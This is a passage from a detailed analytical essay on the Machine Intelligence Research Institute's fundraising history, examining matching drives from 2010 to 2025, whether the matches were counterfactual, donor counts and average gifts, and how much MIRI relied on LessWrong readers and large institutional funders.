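This comes to $1.59 if she thought the other charity did a tenth as much good, and $1 if she thought the two equally good, in which case she had no reason to get up early. Other donors from the effective altruism movement were trying to do the same for other charities, so some of the money MIRI won might otherwise have gone to groups its supporters also admired.

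### The Double Up Drive

Smith's drive returned the same day under a new name. The backers offered $940,000 in matching money for eight charities working on present-day problems, and $200,000 for two concerned with the long-term future, MIRI and REG. REG also administered the drive. The poker player Aaron Merchak gave money specifically for the $200,000 pool.

The pools grew during December. An anonymous backer added $150,000. Tom Crowley, who had pledged half of his winnings to the drive, then won a fantasy-sports championship and added $1.127 million and two more charities to the drive. Donors used up the combined $2.417 million a day before the deadline, and Martin Crowley matched everything given on the last day. The final matching total was over $2.7 million. MIRI's $229,000 was more than its shared pool had held at the start, so at least $29,000 came from these later additions.

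An answer in *Should EAs participate in the Double Up Drive*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that the match seemed to be counterfactual for gifts after the first $2.4 million, and that nobody knew whether it was for earlier gifts. The last day looks different because Martin Crowley's payment depended on what other people gave that day, whereas the earlier pools had a fixed size and donors filled them with time to spare. Tom Crowley's contribution depended on his winning the championship, and he would presumably have kept his word however little other donors gave.

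If Smith was right about how the brothers thought of their winnings, even the last day's match may have affected only which charity got the money. The same answer allowed for the possibility that a gift affects "where and not whether" the backers give. Its writer planned to ask how the match worked as soon as the 2019 drive started.

The answer also advised people to consider saving their donations for the match if it proved genuine, but not to send so many that the backers became reluctant to run it again. This warning applies only if at least some of the money was conditional, because sponsors who were going to pay the full amount anyway would have no reason to mind receiving many donations.

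### Employers

Employers added over $62,000 to the 2018 fundraiser by matching their staff's gifts to MIRI. In 2017, donors who used such programs accounted for over $100,000, though it is unclear whether that sum includes their own gifts.

Kaufman had made an exception for employers that match gifts to any charity. Another advantage of these matches is that one person's claim doesn't use up matching funds that another MIRI donor was about to claim.

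A commenter in *What should counterfactual donation mean*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that many of these matches aren't entirely counterfactual either, because companies probably have a rough budget for matching and would lower the limit per employee if everyone claimed the full amount. An engineer who claims $5,000 for MIRI may then be taking a little money from the charities her colleagues would have chosen in later years. The effect must be small while many employees claim nothing, and an employee who never uses her allowance can be fairly sure that MIRI won't get it.

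## The 2025 drive and its $1.6 million match

MIRI held no fundraisers between 2019 and December 2025. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped fund the Tallinn-Evans challenge fifteen years earlier, backed the 2025 match. He pledged the money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes its matching rules, so donors could learn more about his terms than MIRI had told them about earlier matches by its regular supporters. MIRI was also asking donors to pay for a different kind of work.

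### Six years without a drive

MIRI (2024) explained the gap in an end-of-year update. Donors had given it major support in 2020 and 2021, and it had scaled back its research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its builders intend, while it rethought its strategy in 2021 and 2022. Its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022 (MIRI, 2025), so the money lasted longer. An employee later wrote in the Effective Altruism Forum thread on MIRI's appeal that an ambitious research project of 2020–21 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

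In its 2025 drive, MIRI asked LessWrong readers to fund a return to public outreach, having asked them in winter 2012 to fund its shift from building a movement to doing research. Its main aim was now to warn people that companies racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares, by then MIRI's president, had made that case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list in 2025.

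About seven people, including the two authors, worked on communications. A separate team studied how governments could halt the race and had drafted an international agreement for doing so. MIRI still supported a little alignment research. The book brought MIRI attention, but producing and promoting it had cost far more than it earned.

MIRI did not know how many of its earlier funders would pay for this work. It expected to finish 2025 with $10 million in reserve after spending about $7.1 million that year. It projected a budget of $8 million for 2026 and wanted two years' expenses in hand, which left it $6 million short:

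2 × $8 million − $10 million = $6 million

The target was $6 million, more than twice what the 2017 drive had raised. Donors had to give $4.4 million of this, and Tallinn would contribute up to $1.6 million in matching funds. Reaching a further target of $10 million would let MIRI hire faster and try more projects.

### How Tallinn came to offer the match

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Tallinn's money through its S-Process. Evaluators, known as recommenders, estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organization that applies. An algorithm turns their estimates into suggested grants, and Tallinn settles the final amounts. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended funding from that year's round, including $1,607,000 for MIRI.

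Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were two of the twelve recommenders. They served on the round's Main Track, whose recommenders accounted for $46,000 of MIRI's money. Recommenders on a separate Freedom Track accounted for the other $1,561,000. Soares's and Bourgon's estimates therefore probably had little direct effect on the amount, although recommenders discuss their estimates with one another.

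Matching pledges were new in 2025, and an organization received one only if it asked. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the applicant proposes the match ratio and deadline, and says how much it would like as an ordinary grant before matching begins. MIRI's 1:1 pledge was for $1,392,000, with a deadline of December 31, and was the largest of the 29 that the fund announced.

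The remaining $215,000 was a speculation grant, a quicker award that the fund makes before a round is complete. MIRI probably had to match this part too, because it told donors that the whole $1.6 million depended on their gifts. The fund's totals include $880,000 in speculation grants that it would pay only if the recipients raised outside money, but it did not publish which organizations those were.

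The algorithm favored applicants who asked for a match. If the recommenders think $1 million would do 10 units of good at MIRI and $2 million would do 16, an ordinary $1 million grant scores 10. A $1 million matching pledge scores 16 if MIRI claims all of it at 1:1, because MIRI then receives $2 million in total. For a match like this, the algorithm multiplies the recommenders' estimates for MIRI by 1.6 and reallocates the money among the applicants. The multiplier is smaller if the fund expects MIRI to claim only part of the pledge.

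The fund counts the other donors' dollars as a benefit of Tallinn's pledge, while MIRI tells those donors that their gifts bring in Tallinn's dollars. Hoffman had objected to this kind of double credit.

### What MIRI had to raise

MIRI could claim part of Tallinn's pledge if donors did not give enough to claim all of it. If they gave $500,000, for example, MIRI could claim $500,000. The only minimum was that a charity had to earn at least $10,000 in matching money in a quarter to be paid for that quarter. MIRI had to send the fund copies of its donor acknowledgments, and Tallinn paid after the fund checked them. Gifts from Tallinn or any organization he funded did not count.

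The Survival and Flourishing Fund was less strict about why people gave. A large foundation's grant counted toward the match just as small gifts did. Money promised before the matching pledge existed also counted if it arrived afterwards, and donors did not need to have heard of the match. These rules made Tallinn's payment depend on other people's gifts, but not on whether the match had persuaded anyone to give. A supporter who always gave MIRI $10,000 in December would release another $10,000 by doing so again.

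The fund also described its pledges as non-binding and subject to the funder's final approval. It said it strongly intended to pay, but that logistical trouble or a problem found during its checks could still prevent payment.

### Where unclaimed money would go

The published rules do not cover unclaimed money, but a LessWrong discussion during the drive did. Mueller (2025), in *Alexander Mueller's Shortform*, asked why MIRI was so far from its target. A commenter thought it plausible that new gifts would release matching money. Someone who worked part time for the fund replied that any money MIRI failed to claim would go back to Tallinn, and considered the match "pretty counterfactual".

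However, one personal guess about the 2025 round was that the fund would have given MIRI "less, but not a lot less" if MIRI had never asked for a match. If that is right, Tallinn would have given most of the money without any condition. For example, if the ordinary grant would have been $1.4 million, MIRI gained the chance of another $200,000 from him by asking for a match, plus whatever extra gifts the match attracted, but risked losing most of the $1.4 million.

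However, that choice had already been made by the time donors were deciding whether to give in December. MIRI had asked for the match, and Tallinn would keep whatever donors left unclaimed. Unlike the backers bentarm had doubted in 2011, he had a third party to count the gifts, and someone inside the process said he would withhold the unclaimed money. The condition appears to have been real, even though it applied largely to money Tallinn would otherwise have given.

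How much a donation added still depended on what Tallinn would do with any unclaimed match money. The fund's worker said the total for a round was flexible, so unclaimed money would not automatically go to other applicants. But the 2025 round alone supported dozens of groups working on the dangers of AI, and Tallinn might well have given the money to such groups later.

In the formula for valuing a match, the chance *q* that the backer would withhold the money was close to 1. With a week left, a donor might have put the chance *p* that others would fill the cap at one half. Her dollar would then have been worth $1.50 if she saw no value in Tallinn's other uses for the money, and $1.05 if she thought them nine tenths as good as MIRI. As another reason to give, the worker suggested that a poor response could make the fund less enthusiastic about MIRI in later rounds.

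### The last week

When Mueller asked his question, the total was $547,024 including the match, so donors had given about $273,500. A commenter projected that donors would give only $368,000 by the end of the month, which dates the exchange to about December 23. The commenter thought losing $1.2 million or more of the match would be "borderline catastrophic". Another commenter wondered whether MIRI had funders waiting to step in if the drive failed, but called this pure speculation.

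Donors ended up giving almost five times the projected amount. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) puts their gifts at $1,802,437, which gives this pattern if the first ones arrived on December 1:

| Period | Donors gave | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| December 1–24 | $514,853 | $21,452 |
| December 25–30 | $705,157 | $117,526 |
| December 31 | $582,427 | $582,427 |

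The total was $3,402,437, or 57% of the target, including $1.6 million in matching money. The recap also gives the total as $3,409,437. The higher figure is probably the exact one, because the $7,000 difference equals the gap between the fund's exact figure for the match, $1,607,000, and the rounded $1.6 million. This also suggests that MIRI counted the $215,000 speculation grant as part of the match.

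MIRI called this its largest fundraiser ever, which is true if matching funds are included. Without them, donors gave roughly $400,000 more in 2017, when they contributed about $2.2 million on top of the poker players' match. MIRI mentioned that cryptocurrency prices had fallen in late 2025, which may have discouraged the kind of donor who supplied most of the money in 2017.

In its recap, MIRI credits donors with rallying in the final days to secure the match. According to MIRI's dates, they were still about $387,000 short of the full match at the start of December 31. They closed the gap that day and gave another $195,000 that went unmatched. MIRI wrote that the fund had amplified "the impact of every contribution", but in hindsight a $1,000 gift probably didn't change how much matching money MIRI received, because other donors gave enough to claim it all.

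The margin may have been much smaller than $195,000. In January MIRI had counted just over $1.6 million. It later added pledged payments, checks mailed before the deadline, employers' contributions and grants from donor-advised funds (accounts for setting money aside for charity). Some of this arrived in early 2026, too late to count under the fund's rules, but gifts that MIRI received in the autumn, after the pledge and before the drive, could have counted. MIRI did not publish how much qualified. If the surplus was only a few thousand dollars, MIRI would have lost part of the match if one large donor had not given.

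Taxes may also explain the late rush. Americans must give by December 31 to deduct a gift from that year's taxes, so many donate in the last days of the year. Wealthier donors had another reason to hurry in 2025, since less generous deduction rules were due to take effect in January. Mueller had expected giving to pick up for the season, without mentioning a rally.

The summer 2011 match also ended with a surge of gifts, and donors only just filled the 2013 match, although August has no tax deadline. In summer 2015, when there was no match, at most 21% of the money came in the final week, compared with 71% in 2025. A match deadline can evidently produce a rush by itself, so MIRI's explanation is plausible. But in 2025 the match and the tax year ended on the same night. MIRI's December income in years without a drive would help show how much of the money would have come anyway.

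At least one person responded to the danger of losing the match. The commenter who feared a catastrophe had posted the appeal on Twitter because of it and had given about $1,000 that day. The progress bar may have made the situation look worse than it was. MIRI's later accounts show about $241,000 more in gifts before December 25 than the bar had shown around December 23, so either donations surged over a day or two or MIRI was slow to record them.

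### Returning donors and new ones

MIRI estimated that about 350 people had given, counting all anonymous donors as one. Dividing the money by its published percentages gives these averages:

| Donors | Number | Share of money | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 155 | 62% | about $7,200 |
| New | 195 | 38% | about $3,500 |

MIRI called all of them "small donors", though about fifty gave roughly $5,000 or more. A few much larger gifts could have raised either average, so a typical new donor may have given far less than $3,500.

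The list of larger donors includes Edwin Evans and Richard Schwall, evidently the Rick Schwall of the earlier drives. Both had joined Tallinn in backing the summer 2014 match. All three supported MIRI again in this drive, but only Tallinn backed the match. Evans and Schwall were also among the exceptions that Muehlhauser had made in 2012 to his rule about rationalists.

MIRI did not report how the 195 new donors had found it. The book and its authors' interviews, which millions of people had seen, are an obvious possibility, but some donors may have been reading LessWrong for years. MIRI (2025) posted the appeal there, as it had in earlier drives. One gift was announced in Mueller's discussion on the same site, far fewer than readers reported in 2010 or 2012.

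Nobody announced a gift in the thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader asked MIRI to list its recent projects and their costs, then asked for evidence that its successes had achieved anything valuable. An employee answered that MIRI wanted donors who would pay for a range of experiments, many of which would fail, and that people who preferred to buy a specific, measurable result should give it less. The reader replied that other organizations with equally varied projects still had to answer such questions.

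Another critic objected that MIRI was asking for millions of dollars that could otherwise help the world's poorest people, farmed animals or other groups working on AI safety. The critic doubted that Yudkowsky understood modern AI well enough to justify the request, and the employee defended him at length.

The employee agreed that most of the forum's readers were the wrong kind of donor for MIRI. MIRI had posted there mainly to reach the few who were already interested, and because the communities shared so much history. At least one forum user did give, listing MIRI in *Where did you donate this year* alongside an AI policy fund, a shrimp welfare charity and FarmKind.

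### The gifts of early 2026

In January an anonymous donor approached MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal. Soon after, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, gave $10 million. MIRI announced both gifts in June and said that, together with the drive, they had roughly tripled its reserves. The two gifts came to almost four times what the drive had raised, including the match.

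The anonymous gift resembles Kaufman's example of a foundation that covers a charity's shortfall. By the January count, MIRI was about $2.8 million short, close to what the donor offered. If the donor would have filled a gap of any size, a matched $1,000 gift in December saved the donor $2,000 and left MIRI with the same $6 million. But nothing in the recap suggests that anyone had planned this. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, and a donor willing to give $2.9 million might not have given $5 million after a weaker drive. The drive's good result may even have encouraged the offer.

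MIRI had asked for enough to cover two years. With Moskovitz's gift, it had about $26 million before its 2026 spending, enough for more than three years at the planned rate. People who gave in December to keep MIRI from running short could not have known this, but in hindsight their money mostly helped it expand or plan further ahead.

With these reserves, MIRI also has less need for another appeal. In early November 2026, its updates page listed no fundraiser for that December, but the previous year's was not announced until December 1. MIRI could receive another match through the same channel, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* confirms that the pledge program is continuing.

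## Donor counts, gift sizes and dependence across the drives

Between the end of 2010 and the end of 2025, MIRI ran at least sixteen drives. Here they are side by side, with blanks where no figure has turned up:

| Drive | Who paid the match | Cap | Total | Match in the total? | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2010–11 | Tallinn, Evans | $125,000 | $250,000 | Yes | |
| Summer 2011 | Nineteen backers | $125,000 | $250,000 | Yes | |
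| Winter 2011–12 | Apparently nobody | | | | |
| Summer 2012 | Tallinn and three others | $150,000 | $300,000 | Yes | |
| Winter 2012–13 | Evans and seven others | $115,000 | $230,000 | Yes | |
| Summer 2013 | Tallinn, Andreev, Schwall, Merritt | $200,000 | $400,000 | Yes | |
| Winter 2013–14 | Thiel | $250,000 | $340,000–400,000 (estimate) | Yes | |
| Summer 2014 | Tallinn, Evans, Schwall | $200,000 | over $400,000 | Yes | 116 |
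| Winter 2014 | Thiel | $100,000 | over $200,000 | Yes | 83 |
| Summer 2015 | Nobody | | $631,957 | No match | 263 |
| December 2015 | A few unplanned backers | | $351,298 | Unclear | 175 |
| Autumn 2016 | None reported | | $589,248 | No match | 251 |
| December 2017 | Poker players | $300,000 | $2,504,625 | Yes | 358 |
| Late 2018 | Poker players, companies | Several | $951,817 | Yes | 348 |
| December 2019 | Facebook, employers | Several | $601,120 | Yes, apparently | over 259 |
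| December 2025 | Tallinn | $1.6 million | $3,402,437 | Yes | about 350 |

Some of the table's entries are uncertain. MIRI's *2014 Winter Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) reports more than 75 donors, but the counter on MIRI's appeal page later stopped at 83. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) reports 247 donors and $589,316 for autumn 2016; MIRI (2016) revised these to the figures in the table.

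MIRI (2015) said in its LessWrong appeal that the December 2015 drive would have no match. But the Future of Life Institute's *Why MIRI Matters and Other MIRI News* (2016) mentions "some surprise matching donors", and a LessWrong reader who gave through REG, the poker players' group, counted the gift as doubled. How much these matches added is unknown.

The 2019 fundraiser total of $601,120 evidently includes Facebook's matching money. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* attributes 20% of the total to Facebook's matching event, when supporters gave $77,325 and Facebook matched $45,915 of it. The gifts and the match together make up 20.5% of the total, whereas the gifts alone make up 13%.

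The estimate for winter 2013–14, which is based on the terms of Thiel's three-to-one offer, may be too low. MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) gives averages for the previous five years of $340,000 per summer drive and $250,000 per winter drive. The summer average is consistent with the four summer totals in the table, which average $337,500. If the winter average covers the five drives from 2010–11 to 2014, the two with uncertain totals, 2011–12 and 2013–14, raised about $570,000 between them. The 2011–12 drive sought $100,000, and if it raised less than $170,000, the 2013–14 drive raised more than $400,000.

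### What an average gift conceals

MIRI's donor counts make it possible to work out average gifts from 2014 onward. Each average is the money in the second column divided by the number of donors:

| Drive and money counted | Money | Donors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2014, without the match | $200,000 | 116 | $1,724 |
| Winter 2014, without the match | $100,000 | 83 | $1,205 |
| Summer 2015 | $631,957 | 263 | $2,403 |
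| December 2015 | $351,298 | 175 | $2,007 |
| Autumn 2016 | $589,248 | 251 | $2,348 |
| 2017, everything | $2,504,625 | 358 | $6,996 |
| 2017, without Buterin's gift | $1,740,655 | 357 | $4,876 |
| 2017, without Buterin's gift or the match | $1,440,655 | 357 | $4,035 |
| 2018, everything | $951,817 | 348 | $2,735 |
| 2018, without the 37% that was matching money | $599,645 | 348 | $1,723 |
| 2019, without Facebook's match | $555,205 | 259 | $2,144 |
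| 2025, without the match | $1,802,437 | 350 | $5,150 |

Unlike the summer 2014 average, the summer 2015 average includes money from the usual backers, who gave to that drive directly, as Soares explained. This may account for the apparent 39% rise. If the three backers of 2014 gave $200,000 again, the other 260 donors gave an average of $1,661, slightly less than the year before. MIRI (2015) reported that many more people than in past drives had given between $5,000 and $50,000, but the average could still have fallen if the number of small gifts rose as well.

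MIRI published the most detail about its 2017 drive. Excluding the match, four named donors and another 42 who gave $5,000 to $50,000 supplied 87% of the money. They made up about one in eight of the 358 donors. Roughly 235 donors appear in none of the groups MIRI listed, and nearly all of them must have given less than $500. The median gift was therefore almost certainly under $500, although the average was close to $7,000.

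The 2025 average of $5,150 is more than twice the 2015 figure. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third over that decade, which explains some of the difference, and a few dozen large gifts could explain the rest. About fifty people gave around $5,000 or more in 2025. If the other 300 gave $500 on average, they supplied $150,000 in total, and the fifty averaged about $33,000 each. The $500 is a guess, and the overall average gives no reason to prefer it to another guess, which would change these numbers.

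Lifetime giving is even more uneven. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on April 30, 2026, counts 4,813 contributors in the organization's history and names those who have given at least $5,000 and agreed to be listed. There are 184 entries, adding up to $39.8 million:

| Lifetime total | Entries | Combined | Share of the listed money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million or more | 6 | $29.1 million | 73% |
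| $100,000 to $1 million | 22 | $6.9 million | 17% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 116 | $3.6 million | 9% |
| $5,000 to $10,000 | 40 | $0.3 million | 1% |

The average entry on MIRI's donor list is $217,000 and the median is $21,000. Open Philanthropy accounts for $15.9 million, or 40% of the listed money. MIRI credits donors with "matching funds leveraged" as well as their own gifts, so if a listed donor paid for a match, the same dollars may appear twice, which is the double credit Hoffman described.

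The list also leaves out some of the largest donors. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names or describes twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000, apparently in rough order of size, though it omits the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021 comes first, above Open Philanthropy. If the order is right, this person has given more than $15.9 million, nearly nine times the combined gifts of all donors to the 2025 drive. Another anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2026, is probably the donor who offered $2.9 million to cover the rest of that drive's goal.

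Averages can be misleading even among backers. Eight people put up $115,000 for the winter 2012 match, an average of about $14,400 each, but one of them, Jeff Bone, has given $5,000 in total over his lifetime.

MIRI's public donor list suggests that the middle of its donor base has grown. In 2012, Robin Powell was the eighth-largest listed donor, with monthly gifts totaling just over $20,000. By April 2026, 96 listed donors had given more than $20,000, and Powell ranked 34th with $76,240.

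### Steady counts, changing donors

MIRI's donor counts were 263 in 2015, 358 in 2017, 348 in 2018 and about 350 in 2025. From these counts, MIRI appears to have gained about a hundred donors after 2015 and hardly any since 2017.

The early growth in donor numbers may be partly an illusion. MIRI ran two drives in 2015, with 263 donors in the summer and 175 in December. Anyone who gave to both was counted twice, so between 263 and 438 different people gave. The only drive in 2017 had 358 donors, which may be no more than the total for 2015. The autumn 2016 drive was also a poor guide to the size of the donor base. It missed its target by $160,000, and MIRI's best guess was that many people were waiting until the end of the year to give. That seems to have been right, since later gifts had made up the shortfall by December 22.

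Counts for whole years avoid this problem. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports 745 contributors, 38% more than in 2016, which puts the 2016 figure at about 540. So the number of contributors did grow in 2017, the year of the cryptocurrency boom, but it fell to 637 in 2018, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019). The number of returning donors continued to increase that year, while 27% fewer new people gave.

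More people gave in 2014 than in 2017, even though the two matching drives of 2014 had at most 199 donors between them. Most of the other 2014 donors probably gave through Silicon Valley Gives, a one-day fundraiser that brought in about $175,000. MIRI put the prizes and matching funds at about $63,000 of that, which leaves about $112,000 from its own supporters. If 500 people gave that day, they gave about $220 each on average. MIRI could evidently reach several hundred more people than its drives did, but most of them gave little.

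The 2018 and 2025 drives had about the same number of donors, but most of them were different people. Of the roughly 350 donors in 2025, 155 had given before, so at least 193 of the 348 donors in 2018 did not give in the 2025 drive. About 4,600 people had given to MIRI before the 2025 drive, and only one in thirty of them gave again during it.

These figures are rough because MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person in both 2019 and 2025. It reported significantly more anonymous donors in 2019 than before, so the fall from 348 to 259 that year was smaller than it looks. But no plausible correction would make the 2018 and 2025 donors largely the same people. The similar counts are probably a coincidence after six years, a change of strategy and a bestselling book, and are poor evidence that LessWrong has a fixed number of people willing to support MIRI.

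### The drives in MIRI's income

For a few years, the drives came close to paying for most of MIRI's work. The figures below are from MIRI's annual reviews, which can differ slightly from its audited accounts. The first two years run from March to February.

| Year | All contributions | Drives, including matches | Drives' share | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about $900,000 | $530,000 | 59% | |
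| 2013 | $1,570,000 | at least $740,000 | about half | |
| 2014 | $1,237,557 | about $600,000 | 48% | |
| 2015 | $1,584,109 | $960,159 | 61% | |
| 2016 | about $2.3 million | $589,248 | 26% | $500,000 (22%) |
| 2017 | $5,849,500 | $2,504,625 | 43% | $1,250,000 (21%) |
| 2018 | about $5.1 million | $951,817 | 19% | $1,400,000 (27%) |

The totals for 2012 and 2016 come from the growth rates MIRI reported for the following years. For 2015, the table uses the slightly different drive totals in MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) so that both columns use the same accounting basis.

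Much of the drive money came from the backers who put up the matching funds. In 2014 they supplied $300,000 of the $600,000 from the two drives, and everyone else's gifts to the drives made up about 24% of MIRI's income that year. The Thiel Foundation alone gave nearly as much, with $250,000 including its match, or 20% of income.

MIRI's income rose by 28% in 2015 even though Thiel stopped giving that year, but small donors did not replace most of his money. An anonymous funder made a one-time gift of $219,000, the Future of Life Institute paid $166,943 in grants, and at least $137,023 came through REG and a related foundation. Together, these three sources gave about twice what Thiel had given in 2014. Excluding those sources from 2015 and Thiel's giving from 2014, MIRI's income rose by 7%, from about $988,000 to $1,061,000. Its regular supporters would have kept it running without Thiel,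 but would hardly have funded the growth it wanted. It was planning for a budget of close to $2 million a year by mid-2017.

Large institutions then supplied much of the growth. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave 27% of MIRI's income, an anonymous Ethereum investor gave 20%, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave 10%. Donors to the drive gave about $600,000 of their own money, or 12%.

Their giving was much steadier than the drive totals suggest. After removing the match and the four largest named gifts from 2017, and the matching money from 2018 and 2019, these amounts remain:

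| Drive | Remaining money |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2016 | $589,000 |
| December 2017 | $914,000 |
| Late 2018 | $600,000 |
| December 2019 | $555,000 |

The 2017 drive raised more than four times as much as the one before it, but 55% more on this measure. MIRI wrote in 2016 that it wanted funding for researchers' salaries that was "stable" at the level of the donor community, if not of each individual. It more or less had that, but the organization grew. The $914,000 was about 44% of MIRI's spending in 2017, while the $600,000 was only 16% of its $3.75 million spending in 2018.

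In 2025 donors gave MIRI $1.8 million, equal to 23% of its planned 2026 budget. A full comparison with 2025 income requires the 2025 audit, which MIRI expects to publish in late 2026.

### How much came from LessWrong

None of these figures counts forum readers separately from other donors. The best basis for an estimate is MIRI's survey of people who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013. Of about 35 people, 21 had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's blog posts and four through his Harry Potter story.

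That year Thiel, Tallinn and the Ripple founder McCaleb together gave $875,000, and other individuals gave $690,000, including employers' matches. If the survey shares apply to the $690,000, people who first met MIRI through the blogs gave about $414,000, or 26% of its income. Adding readers of the Harry Potter story brings this to about $493,000, or 31%. Without McCaleb's unusually large gift, these shares would be 40% and 47%.

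The survey could overstate or understate LessWrong's role in donations. It covered only larger donors, and it asked how they had first come across MIRI. Someone who first heard of MIRI at a conference might have become a donor after years on LessWrong, while someone who read one essay in 2008 might have given because of a friend.

Still, a quarter to a third of income is far from total reliance, and less than Yudkowsky's 2012 remark about being unable to raise much without rationalists might suggest. But he was right about where new donors came from. In its review of 2013, MIRI wrote that it was still very difficult to win donors who had not already spent time around effective altruism, rationality or the study of existential risk. It decided to steer new contacts toward those communities first and, in most cases, not to ask them for money immediately. MIRI therefore also hoped that LessWrong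 would be where future donors learned to care about its work.

LessWrong readers' direct share of MIRI's income must have fallen after 2016. Even if every donor to the 2018 drive was a reader, their own gifts to it made up only an eighth of that year's income. But some of the institutions that replaced these donors had close ties to the same circles. The Long-Term Future Fund was part of the effective altruism movement, and MIRI's leaders helped evaluate applicants for Tallinn's money in 2025, although this probably had little direct effect on MIRI's own grant. If "community" means these overlapping groups rather than LessWrong alone, MIRI's reliance on it fell much less.

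### When donors are also colleagues

MIRI's donors and recruits came from the same circles. Patrick LaVictoire, whose gift completed Thiel's match in December 2013, joined MIRI as a researcher in March 2015 and has given $117,199 in total. Mihály Bárász helped back the winter 2012 match, attended MIRI's workshops and received a job offer in 2015; he has given $51,623. Three of the five researchers MIRI named among its hires in 2017, Sam Eisenstat, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton, are also listed as donors. Blake Borgeson, a biologist who helped MIRI with recruiting, has given $510,492 and joined its board.

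Some of these gifts may have come after MIRI hired the donor, and there is nothing improper about working for a charity one supports. People this close to MIRI also knew far more about its research than an ordinary donor could. But they had usually accepted its basic argument about AI before they gave or applied for a job. Their support is good evidence that MIRI could persuade people who engaged with its ideas at length, but weaker evidence that the ideas were right.

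In the survey, 25 of 35 larger donors first encountered MIRI through Yudkowsky's writing, so their gifts are not 25 independent judgments that AI is dangerous and that MIRI can help. Most of them had learned to think about the problem from the person whose work they were funding, in many cases on a forum his organization ran. A mistake in his argument could have passed to all of them.

When MIRI was raising money at the end of 2016, it pointed readers to four "external endorsements" of it as a good place to give. One was by Ben Hoskin, whose lifetime gifts to MIRI had reached $94,369 by 2026. His evaluation was external only in the sense that he did not work there, though he may have given much of that money later, and a donor has good reason to study a charity carefully.

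MIRI missed its $1 million goal in 2019 by almost $400,000 and offered several possible reasons. Some supporters had moved from earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) into direct work, partly because 80,000 Hours, a careers organization popular in effective altruism, had changed its advice. Others were waiting for the price of Ethereum to recover. MIRI had also encouraged people to give sooner, which may have moved some gifts forward to 2017 and 2018. People who get their ideas from the same places tend to change their minds together, so a charity with supporters in many unconnected groups would have been less exposed to one organization's career advice or the price of one currency.

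MIRI did not know how much each of these factors mattered. It also pointed out that one to four large donors strongly affect each drive, and that nobody gave more than $100,000 in 2019. The lack of a gift that large could by itself account for most of the shortfall.

### Did the donors hold MIRI to account?

These supporters were unusually willing to criticize, which counts against the worry about scrutiny. Bentarm questioned the match while it was open, SilasBarta kept asking for evidence about the minicamp, and Karnofsky argued against funding MIRI on MIRI's own forum. Few charities host arguments like these below their own appeals. The critics were often donors too. A Benjamin R Hoffman, presumably the critic of matching, is listed as having contributed $12,332.

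Some of the criticism may have helped persuade MIRI to get outside checks of its accounts, though the theft of 2009 was probably a stronger reason than any comment. In 2012 Muehlhauser answered a complaint about unaudited accounts by saying that MIRI was preparing for an audit. Its website now lists an independent accountant's review, which is a lighter check than an audit, for each year from 2012 to 2015, and full audits from 2016.

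Donors had more trouble judging the research. From 2017 MIRI kept many of its results private by default. By 2019 several donors had told it that they disagreed with this policy or could no longer compare MIRI with other places to give. Some gave less or stopped giving as a result, as attentive donors should. But withholding money is a crude way to assess unpublished mathematics. Unlike an individual giving $500, Open Philanthropy could ask technical advisers to examine MIRI's work in detail, and the advisers disagreed about whether it would be useful.

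Small donors protected MIRI from having to please a single funder, at least while it was small. By 2015 they had given enough for it to survive Thiel's departure, and their gifts also helped it with the public support test. By 2018 this protection was weaker. If Open Philanthropy had withdrawn that year, the drive's donors would have had to give more than three times as much to make up the difference.

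MIRI's dependence on the forum is especially easy to exaggerate here. If LessWrong's readers had stopped giving in 2013, MIRI would probably have had to cut its research staff, then only a few people, or find another donor as large as Thiel. If all 350 or so donors had given nothing in 2025, it would have lost their $1.8 million and Tallinn's $1.6 million match. That loss would have been serious in December, but two gifts worth $12.9 million arrived early the next year, so MIRI probably would not have had to close.

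MIRI would have found it harder to replace the people than the money. Its researchers, board members and long-term backers came from the same circles as its small donors, and it had spent years drawing them in. Even with a large gift to cover salaries, MIRI would still have needed to find researchers who already knew the problems and wanted to work on them.
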